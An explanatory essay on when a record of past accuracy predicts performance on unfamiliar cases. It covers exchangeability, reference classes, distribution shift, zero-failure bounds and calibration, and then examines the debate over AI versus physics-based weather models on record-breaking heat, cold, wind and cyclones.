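# When a strong track record misleads: trusting AI systems and forecasters on unfamiliar cases

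## What a record of past accuracy can show

A track record is the scored results of a system's or a person's past predictions or actions. Weather models, hospital alarms, driverless cars and people who enter forecasting tournaments all have track records. People deciding whether to rely on the next prediction usually look first at aggregate accuracy, the average score over all past cases, whatever their type. This is sensible for much ordinary work, and a system with a long and good record has earned more trust than a system with none. But how informative the average is about the next case depends on how closely that case resembles the past ones, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether it does.

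Statisticians and philosophers have long studied inference from past cases to the next one. Machine learning researchers took up the problem later, when models that did well in testing failed in use. Between them, they have worked out fairly precisely what this inference assumes and how much can go wrong when the assumption is false.

### From past success to the next case

Suppose a system has answered 960 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and its operator concludes that it has about a 96% chance of getting a new question right. Anybody can check the count, but the conclusion also assumes that the new question is the same sort of question as the old ones, and no number of past successes can establish that.

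The exact form of the second premise is called exchangeability, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti discussed in *La prévision* (1937). Past and new cases are exchangeable if reordering their results doesn't change the joint probability. With three cases, the sequence right, right, wrong must be as probable as wrong, right, right, and the same must hold for every reordering of any number of cases. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe this as the judgement that "labels do not matter". Knowing that a case was the 12th or the 1,001st gives no reason to expect a different result.

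Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and it has to be if anyone is to learn from experience. Fortini and Petrone use the example of an urn that holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportion. If a person already knew the proportion, earlier draws would carry no information about the next one. Because the person does not know it, each white ball is a reason to expect more white balls, while the order of the draws remains irrelevant. For a sequence without end, de Finetti proved that anyone who judges it exchangeable reasons as if there were a single unknown success rate, with each case succeeding independently at that rate. Write Xᵢ = 1 for a success on case i and 0 for a failure. De Finetti also proved that, as n grows,

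|P(Xₙ₊₁ = 1 | X₁, …, Xₙ) − (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n| → 0

The first term is the person's probability of success on the next case, and the second is the share of successes so far. The gap between them shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. This justifies going from a record of 960 successes in 1,000 cases to a probability of about 96% for the next one, at least for someone who did not rule out that rate at the start.

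Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability expresses a person's information about a sequence, not a physical property of it. Two people can therefore properly draw different conclusions from the same record. An operator who knows nothing about question 1,001 has no reason to treat it differently from the earlier questions. A colleague who notices that it is in Icelandic, when all the earlier ones were in English, does have a reason, and can no longer assume by default that the 96% applies. The colleague can still treat cases as exchangeable within groups but not across them, which is a form of what statisticians call partial exchangeability. The useful groups are case types, meaning groups defined by features that an operator can see before the outcome. A group such as "the questions that are hard for the system" doesn't help if an operator can identify its members only from the wrong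 answers.

### Which past cases to count

An operator who starts sorting past cases into classes has no obvious place to stop. Suppose a translation system gets 96% of all sentences right, 99% of sentences from news reports and 88% of sentences in Icelandic, and the next sentence comes from an Icelandic news report. The set of past cases whose success rate we use to judge a new case is its reference class. This sentence has at least three possible reference classes, each with a different success rate. Icelandic news is a narrower class still, but it might contain only four past sentences. Narrower classes resemble the new case more closely but hold fewer past cases, and the narrowest possible class holds only the new case, which has no track record.

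Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have often treated it as a difficulty only for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class of events. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of the other main interpretations of probability face their own forms of it, including de Finetti's subjective interpretation. He also argued that the versions that avoid the problem leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. Hájek then divided the problem into two questions. The first, what the probability of an event really is, disappears if every probability is conditional from the outset. There is then one probability given "Icelandic" and another given "news", and no further fact about which is the true one. The second question, which of these probabilities to act on, remains.

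The first half of Hájek's argument is useful to anyone relying on a track record, because it shows that "This system is 96% accurate" is incomplete until someone specifies the kind of cases. The second half, the problem of choosing which group of cases to rely on, has no general solution, but it is more manageable in practice than in philosophy. When a system makes many thousands of predictions, its operators can check its accuracy on many overlapping groups at once. A figure that holds in all of them is safer to use than one that holds only overall, but this check is unreliable for groups with hardly any cases.

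### How new cases come to differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a record was built on and the cases now faced. An out-of-distribution case is a single case unlike those in the training data or the record. Writers long used different names for the same kinds of shift, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to put the terms in order in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Let x be the inputs a system can observe and y the outcome it has to predict. In a distribution shift, the joint distribution of x and y has changed, and how it has changed matters a good deal.

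With covariate shift, the inputs are new but the link from input to outcome is the same. For example, a company might test a speech recogniser on adults and then sell it to schools. Children's voices sound different, but a given stretch of sound still stands for the same words. A system that had learned the link correctly for all voices would lose no accuracy. In practice, models learn the link only where they have data, and they also pick up shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), one of many works to describe this, lists image textures, background artefacts and rare words among the features that predict the right label on average but have no causal connection to it. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass under them will do worse when the cow is on a beach.

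Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Sebastian Raschka's textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam, when only 10% of real mail is. In a made-up case where the filter catches 98% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of good messages, its accuracy on the balanced mail is 94%, and 91% of the messages it flags are spam. On the real mail, with the same error rates, its accuracy drops only to 90.8%, but just 52% of the messages it flags are spam.

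In concept shift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose an estate agent's model predicts sale prices from floor area, age and neighbourhood, and then interest rates jump. The houses on the market are similar to last year's, but each sells for less. The agent could not detect this change from the inputs, whereas a school could tell that its pupils are not adults before the recogniser transcribed anything. Of the three types of shift, only covariate shift is reliably visible before outcomes are known.

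### The arithmetic of a mixed record

Most records contain some unfamiliar cases, so one might hope that poor performance on them would pull the average down far enough to notice. It usually does not. Let w be the share of unfamiliar cases, a the accuracy on familiar cases and b the accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Then

aggregate accuracy = (1 − w) × a + w × b

If 98% of cases are familiar, a system that is right on 97% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones has an aggregate accuracy of 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 96.1%. If its developers improve its accuracy on unfamiliar cases to 90%, the aggregate rises only to 96.9%. On yes-or-no questions, 50% is no better than guessing, yet the figure that a buyer is likely to see changes by less than one percentage point. If each version is tested on 1,000 cases, that difference is about the size of its standard error, so chance alone could produce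 or reverse it.

The difference shows when the mix changes.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Aggregate if 50% right on them | Aggregate if 90% right on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 82.9% | 94.9% |

If unfamiliar cases grow from 2% to 30% of the work, the first system falls to 82.9% and the second only to 94.9%. Neither system's accuracy on each type of case has changed, so the new figures come entirely from the weights. The original 96.1% is also weak evidence about b, because with w at 2%, raising b from 0 to 100% raises the aggregate by only two points, from 95.1% to 97.1%.

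The mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases does not matter when judging a single case. If the operator can see that the case is unfamiliar, the relevant accuracy for the first system is 50%, as it was throughout the years when its aggregate accuracy was 96.1%. In those years, unfamiliar cases made up 2% of the work and about a quarter of the errors.

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for each type of case, but some types may have too few cases to measure it reliably. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers tested methods for reducing image classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. They chose among versions of each model by average accuracy across groups on a validation set, which is data held back for that purpose. In all but one of the datasets, each minority group had only two samples. The validation scores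 substantially overestimated accuracy on the final test, and for the more complex shortcuts they sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets both samples right one time in four, so a search over many versions is bound to find some that seem to have stopped relying on the shortcut.

### A record without failures

The shortage is easiest to overlook when there have been no failures at all. A perfect record seems to leave nothing to break down by type, but it is possible to work out how bad the true failure rate could be. Let p be that rate, and suppose that cases are independent and all carry the same risk. The chance of one success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely such a run. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to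 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Although every series had recorded zero such events, the upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations in some series to 120 in 1,000 in others, a thirtyfold difference in what the same record could rule out.

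After 300 successes the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), about 1%. But if only 6 of the 300 cases were of a new type, the same 2% as in the mixture above, then n for that type is 6 and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), about 39%. (The rule of three, which should not be used on small numbers, would give 50%.) A run of 300 cases without a failure is therefore compatible with a system that fails on more than a third of the new type. To bring the limit for that type down to 1%, the operator would need 299 successes on it, which would take about 15,000 cases in all if one case in fifty is still of the new type. The same reasoning applies to driving miles, most of which a fleet covers on ordinary roads.

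The 39% limit means that if the new type's failure rate were any higher, six successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the new type probably fails 39% of the time, or that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. The limit also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred patients from one ward in one week may share a nurse, a scanner and an outbreak of flu, so they count as fewer than 300 separate tests.

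*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) raises a reasonable objection to using upper limits at all. It argues that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, by putting everything they already know into a prior distribution, updating it on the data, and reporting all of the resulting uncertainty. Upper limits can lead to worse decisions when later calculations treat them as best estimates. Falling back on a supposedly uninformative prior isn't safe either, because there are several and they give different answers. After six successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, gives a 12.5% chance of failure on the next case. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 7%.

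The objection is sound, and it shows that the 1% and the 39% both rest on extreme assumptions about how familiar and new cases are related. Using 1% for a new case assumes that the 294 familiar successes count in full, and using 39% assumes that they count for nothing. The truth will usually lie between, and where it lies depends on why the system succeeds on familiar cases and whether the same reasons apply to the new ones. An engineer may know a good deal about that, but the knowledge has to come from something other than the tally.

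### A bound on error in a new setting

Machine learning theory offers a more systematic account of what that outside knowledge has to cover. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one set of cases will do well on another. Their running example is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then goes to a new user, who receives different mail. Call the old setting S and the new one T, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a model h in each. For a yes-or-no classification task they proved that

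ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A model's error on new cases is at most the sum of its error on old cases, the distance between the distributions of old and new cases, and the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on both.

The distance d depends on the class of models the developers are choosing from. Any two models in the class disagree with each other at some rate on old cases and at some rate on new ones. The largest difference between these two rates, across all pairs, is ½ d. A change that affects no model's output, such as a new font in mail headers that none of them uses as input, adds nothing to the distance. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on old cases plus new cases, that any single model in the class could achieve.

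On new cases, h's error rate is at most the ideal joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on new cases than on old ones. On old cases, the models disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

A track record measures only the first term on the right-hand side, ε_S(h). Estimating the distance requires a sample of new cases, but not their outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simple version of it by mixing old and new cases and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does little better than chance, the two settings are close, at least as measured with that class of models. With a finite sample, the bound includes an extra allowance for estimation error,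 which shrinks as the number of cases grows. An operator can therefore learn something about the distance before any of the system's predictions in the new setting have been scored.

λ can't be estimated from unsorted mail, because it includes an error rate on new cases, and computing an error rate requires the right answers. Suppose the new user gets exactly the same mail as the old users, a fifth of it newsletters, which the old users want and the new user regards as spam. The inputs are identical, so the distance is zero, but a filter that was perfect for the old users is now wrong on 20% of messages. Any single model must get each newsletter wrong for either the old users or the new one, so λ is at least 20%, and it accounts for the entire rise in error. This is pure concept shift, and neither a longer record with the old users nor more unsorted mail from the new one would reveal it.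 Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the applications they have in mind, on the plausible assumption that people generally agree about what is spam.

The bound only caps the error on new cases, so a large distance does not mean that a system will fail. A model that has learned the right rule may be just as accurate on very different inputs. A few scored cases from the new setting also help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive opinions from negative ones, using a weighted mix of old and new examples. Well-chosen weights, with less weight on the old examples, did better than using only the old examples, only the new ones, or all of them equally.

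### Scoring stated probabilities

Many forecasters and some AI systems give a probability along with, or instead of, a flat answer. A system that is unreliable on unfamiliar cases does much less harm if it states lower confidence on those cases. Whether it does depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell in advance which cases it will get right and which it will get wrong.

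The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

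Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 80 familiar and 20 unfamiliar. It gets 76 of the familiar ones and 4 of the unfamiliar ones right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Here are three ways it might state its confidence in those answers.

| Confidence on familiar cases | Confidence on unfamiliar cases | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.138 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.070 |

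The version that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated over the 100 questions but has no discrimination. Its stated probability is 15 points too low on familiar cases and 60 points too high on unfamiliar ones, and these errors cancel across the whole set. The version that states 70% and 50% separates the two types but gives the wrong probability for each, and it still does better than the version that always states 80%. The version that states 95% and 20% separates the two types and gives the right probability for each.

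In this example the scores are so far apart because a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar. The Brier score is an average, so, as with the mixed record, unfamiliar cases have little effect on it when they are rare. The system described earlier is right on 97% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 2% of its cases are unfamiliar. If it states 97% confidence every time, its Brier score is 0.038. If it recognises each unfamiliar case and drops to 50%, its score is 0.034. An operator would much prefer the second system, because its stated confidence shows when to call for help, but the two scores differ by only 0.004.

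## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather models have unusually full track records because they forecast the whole globe every day and the outcomes are known within days. The best AI models are now more accurate overall than the physics-based models that forecasters have relied on for decades. In April 2026, however, a team of climate scientists and statisticians reported that the ranking reversed for record-breaking heat, cold and wind. By October, two other groups had replied that much of the reversal came from the design of the test. Part of their reply was about sorting cases by how they turned out, which is an easy mistake to make with any track record.

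### Two ways of forecasting

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, step by step into the future. The leading one belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and its most detailed single run is called HRES.

Most AI weather models are neural networks that contain no physics equations. Developers train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later, often six. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap between its predictions and ERA5. To forecast ten days ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. The forecast takes minutes on a single chip,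 while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

The equations of physics apply at 45 degrees even in a place where that temperature has never been measured. A network's forecast at that temperature depends on how it extrapolates from the patterns in its training data. Record-breaking weather is thus a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs differ from those in training but their relationship to the outcome stays the same.

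### A lead that reverses on records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells, each a quarter of a degree across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period for most of the models. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record, so a mild January day could set a heat record if no January day in that cell had been warmer.

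In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can set many of these records, because it can cover hundreds of neighbouring cells and last for days. With two readings a day for each cell, there were about 179 million temperature values that year. Only about one in 900 was a heat or cold record, far too few to change an average much.

The team measured accuracy by root mean square error, which weights large errors heavily. Over all the data from 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The pattern was the same in data from 2018.

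The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's errors on cold records were nearly constant, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind only slightly. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their output were softly capped near the most extreme values in the training data. They expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble because they train on the same historical data.

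### Removing the strong storms from training

Controlling what the training data contain tests extrapolation more directly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that takes relatively little computing power to train. Tropical cyclones with lower air pressure at their centre are stronger. The researchers deleted every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another with a random quarter of the data deleted but the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

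The versions trained on strong storms forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a storm's pressure was already below 988 hPa at the start of a forecast, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output looked like an ordinary forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign of the error. It was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather in general and weaker storms, so nobody could have told from the aggregate scores which version would fail on strong storms.

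This evidence is stronger than a comparison between an AI model and a physics-based one, because the versions differ only in their training data. Any unfairness in how the storms were chosen or the forecasts scored affects all the versions alike. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only one older model and one kind of weather.

In the same experiment, when the researchers removed strong storms in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, FourCastNet could still forecast strengthening storms in that basin, though less well than the version trained on all the storms. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well. Training on storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressures but draw their energy from a different process, did not help.

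Something similar seems to have happened in Dubai in April 2024, when an area 100 kilometres wide averaged 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute the successes to similar storms in the training data, at least as wet, from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would settle the question but would be very expensive, so they relied on partial retraining and on tracing which regions influence the forecast.

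So a local record isn't necessarily out of distribution for a model trained on the whole globe, which complicates both sides' claims. Many of Zhang and colleagues' 162,751 heat records must resemble past weather somewhere else, and correctly forecasting one of those doesn't show that an AI model can extrapolate.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues chose the cells for their record test because the weather there turned out to be extreme. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that selecting cases by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster look bad.

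Let Y be how far the temperature departs from normal on some day, and suppose that

Y = S + N

where S, the signal, is the part that the best possible forecaster can work out in advance, and N, the noise, is the part that nobody can. Suppose also that S and N are independent, average zero and vary by equal amounts in the same way. The best forecast of the average outcome is then simply S. Across all days when this forecaster says "5 degrees above normal", the temperature averages 5 degrees above normal, because the noise cancels out.

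Suppose we look only at the days that turned out 10 degrees above normal, so that S + N = 10. Since S and N have the same distribution, each averages 5 on those days. The forecaster could predict only S, so the forecasts average 5 degrees above normal, half of what happened. No one could have done better. These days are in the sample partly because luck pushed the temperature up, so judging the forecaster on them alone counts that luck as forecast error.

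Lerch and colleagues' formula gives the average shortfall when the distributions are bell-shaped. If noise accounts for a share s of the variance, forecasts for days that turn out y degrees above normal average (1 − s) × y degrees above normal, so they fall short by s × y. When noise accounts for half the variance, for example, forecasts for days 12 degrees above normal fall short by an average of 6 degrees. Even a perfect mean forecast therefore has errors that grow in proportion to how extreme the outcome is, much like the errors that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a cap.

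Lerch and colleagues also simulated a deliberately wrong forecaster, the "extremist", who always adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to the perfect forecast. Noise accounts for two thirds of the outcome's variance in this simulation.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
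| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases, so anyone who expects scrutiny only after disasters has a reason to predict disaster constantly. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that asks about its demand forecast only when the strawberries have sold out by midday. Scrutiny can have much more serious consequences. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

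Selecting days by forecast avoids this effect. If an operator collects all the days forecast to be 10 degrees above normal, some will turn out warmer than forecast and others cooler, and a sound forecast will be right on average.

The selection effect can explain more of Zhang and colleagues' result when there is more noise. Lerch and colleagues found that when the signal is strong, the extremist does worse even on the extreme cases. Temperature two days ahead is fairly predictable, so the selection effect should be modest there and grow with lead time. But the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times, which suggests that something else also contributed.

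### One forecast of the average, one possible future

One possible explanation is that the two kinds of model were forecasting different things. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that training a network on squared error pushes it towards predicting the average of all possible outcomes. That average is milder than the most extreme outcomes. HRES computes one possible future, which may reach an extreme, overshoot it or miss it.

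This accounts well for the shortage of records in the AI forecasts. In the example with equal signal and noise, 5% of outcomes are more than 1.64 standard deviations above normal. A perfect mean forecast exceeds that threshold only 1% of the time, while a single realistic run exceeds it about 5% of the time.

This explanation accounts less well for HRES's smaller errors on the records that did occur. A single run is the signal plus its own noise, and that noise still averages zero on days chosen because chance made the real weather extreme. On days that turned out 10 degrees above normal, such a run would average 5 degrees above normal, as the mean forecast does, but its extra scatter would make its errors larger. HRES must have had some other advantage on the record days, such as better information, a tendency to forecast extremes or an easier target.

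### Selecting by forecast instead

To guard against the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had adjusted to ECMWF's current data. They used only cases in which both models forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

This is the right kind of check, but it covers only part of their claim. It measures how accurate the two models are when both forecast a record, so it leaves out every record that GraphCast missed, which was the failure that worried them most.

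It also leaves open what to count as the truth. No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice. They scored the AI models against ERA5, the reconstruction those models were trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored both kinds of model against both reconstructions. These are the root mean square errors, in degrees, of forecasts made two days before heat records in ERA5.

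| Model | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |

When each model is scored against its own reconstruction, HRES has the lower error, 0.87 against 1.42. It also has the lower error when both are scored against the operational analysis, but a much higher one when both are scored against ERA5. The 0.87 is lower than HRES's error over all temperatures, 0.96, which is odd for the hardest cases of the year. A likely reason is that picking the highest values in ERA5 also picks cases where ERA5 itself is too high, and the operational analysis need not share those errors. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the operational analysis showed slightly milder temperatures on these records and suspected that selection was the cause.

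Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same reversal when they redid the check that selects cases by forecast. In the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 degrees, versus 1.31 for HRES), while HRES had the smaller error against the operational analysis (0.90 degrees, versus 1.09 for GraphCast). The check therefore removes the forecaster's dilemma but doesn't settle which model forecasts record heat better. Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational AI models, using the operational analysis as the reference for all of them. HRES performed best, even though GraphCast's developers had adjusted its operational version on data that included the test year.

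For wind, the evidence against the AI models is stronger but not conclusive. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records, regardless of which reconstruction was used to select the records or measure the errors. On wind records that both HRES and the AI model forecast, the AI models did better when compared with ERA5, but results were mixed when compared with the operational analysis.

AI forecasts that are too mild can still be informative. If a model's forecast of 36 degrees usually comes before a day of 39, a forecaster who knows this can correct for it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the forecasts contain after such a correction. They studied the same models as Zhang and colleagues, and fitted a statistical conversion from each model's past forecasts to probabilities.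 After conversion, the AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. Because the conversion was fitted and tested on the same data, the results may overstate how much a forecaster could have learned from the forecasts at the time.

### Scoring whole ensembles

Forecasting centres seldom rely on a single run. They run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting points and treat the share of runs, or members, that pass a threshold as the probability of passing it. Newer AI models also produce these sets of runs, called ensembles. Using ensembles from both AI and conventional models avoids comparing an average with a single possible future, because each supplies a range of outcomes.

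It also allows scores that emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. The Brier score can rate the stated probability of a record in every case, including the vast majority where no record occurs. To rate severity too, researchers use a threshold-weighted score. Let r be the old record, p(z) the forecast probability that the temperature will exceed z, and o(z) the outcome, which is 1 if it does exceed z and 0 if not. The score is

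∫ (p(z) − o(z))² dz, taken over all z above r

This score adds together the Brier scores for every temperature above the record, and lower is better. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of a forecast centred on 41 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, where the record is 40. If the temperature reaches 43, the forecast is penalised for giving too little probability to reaching 42 and 43. If it reaches only 38, the forecast is penalised for giving an 84% probability to a record. A forecaster who always predicted extremes would incur this second penalty nearly every day. The threshold r comes from past data, so the outcome doesn't affect which cases count.

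Wessel and colleagues used scores of this kind to compare two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also found that, depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every member of WeatherNext 2.

That figure can mislead because it is also based on cases selected by outcome. An ensemble with one member at 60 degrees every day would miss no records. Much of the gap also arises because the members of the physics ensemble are too similar near the ground. Forecasting centres routinely use a statistical correction to widen and shift the raw forecasts. After a standard correction, the physics ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records, about the same as WeatherNext 2.

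The Brier scores are better evidence because they penalize false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the raw physics ensemble on heat records, and the corrected physics ensemble scored 14% better than the raw one. These figures use the operational analysis as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the ranking depended on the score and the time of day. The two reconstructions differ considerably on which records were broken. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and by 19% at three and a half days. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles.

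### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether AI models keep their lead as the weather moves further past the old record. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble in 2022, and measured how far each record exceeded the old one in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI lead for heat grew. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better at the level of the old record and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The lead would probably have shrunk if AI forecasts, but not the physics ensemble's, had been capped near past extremes.

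However, the growth does not show that the AI models can foresee the worst heat. Only 28 heat cases in 2022 were that extreme, and some may have come from the same heatwave. Three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics ensemble on those cases. Their lead came from the other days, when the physics ensemble often predicted extreme heat that never arrived. It forecast heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, perhaps partly because the physics model's own climate differs from ERA5's. Fewer false alarms are still a real benefit to anyone who has to issue warnings.

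The cold forecasts are better evidence of skill beyond the record. In two-day forecasts for 203 cases of extreme cold that occurred just as far beyond the record, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics ensemble. For wind, three of the four scored better than the physics ensemble at the level of the old record at every lead time. But in ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations beyond the record, two of those three scored about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. The fourth, a deliberately small model, scored worse on wind throughout.

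Tropical cyclone forecasts show a similar split between a storm's path and its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the path better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately. Developers may be able to fix this by adding the missing cases to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its intensity forecasts were better than those of specialised regional models, which global AI systems had not managed before.

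### What survives of each claim

Zhang and colleagues were right that a single temperature forecast from GraphCast or FuXi will usually be too mild on a record-breaking day, and that users can't tell this from the models' excellent average accuracy. They were also right to support keeping physics-based models running. Their broader claim, that the growing errors reveal a structural cap, does not follow, because a perfect forecast of the average would show growing errors too. They expected probabilistic AI models to share the problem, but this has not happened so far for heat and cold. The best evidence for a real limit on extrapolation is the FourCastNet experiment, which applies to storms stronger than any similar storm in the training data, a narrower group than local records.

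The replies show that AI ensembles can forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble when false alarms count as well as misses. The evidence covers a single year and includes only a handful of cases of the most extreme heat. It does not show that AI models can extrapolate, because much of the weather that breaks a record in one place has already happened somewhere else. Wessel and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

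### Sorting cases before the outcome

A forecaster can't treat "record-breaking days" as a case type, because nobody knows on Monday whether Thursday will break the record.

Results from Van Velthoven and colleagues show how much sorting cases by forecast differs from sorting them by outcome. When GraphCast forecast a heat record two days ahead in 2020, ERA5 showed a record 74% of the time, but GraphCast forecast only 34% of all the heat records in ERA5. A forecaster who sees GraphCast predict record heat can use the 74%, because it describes past cases that looked the same at that stage. A city's emergency planners need the 34% to estimate how many records the model will miss. That figure is no guide to any particular day, and a model could raise it to 100% by forecasting a record every day.

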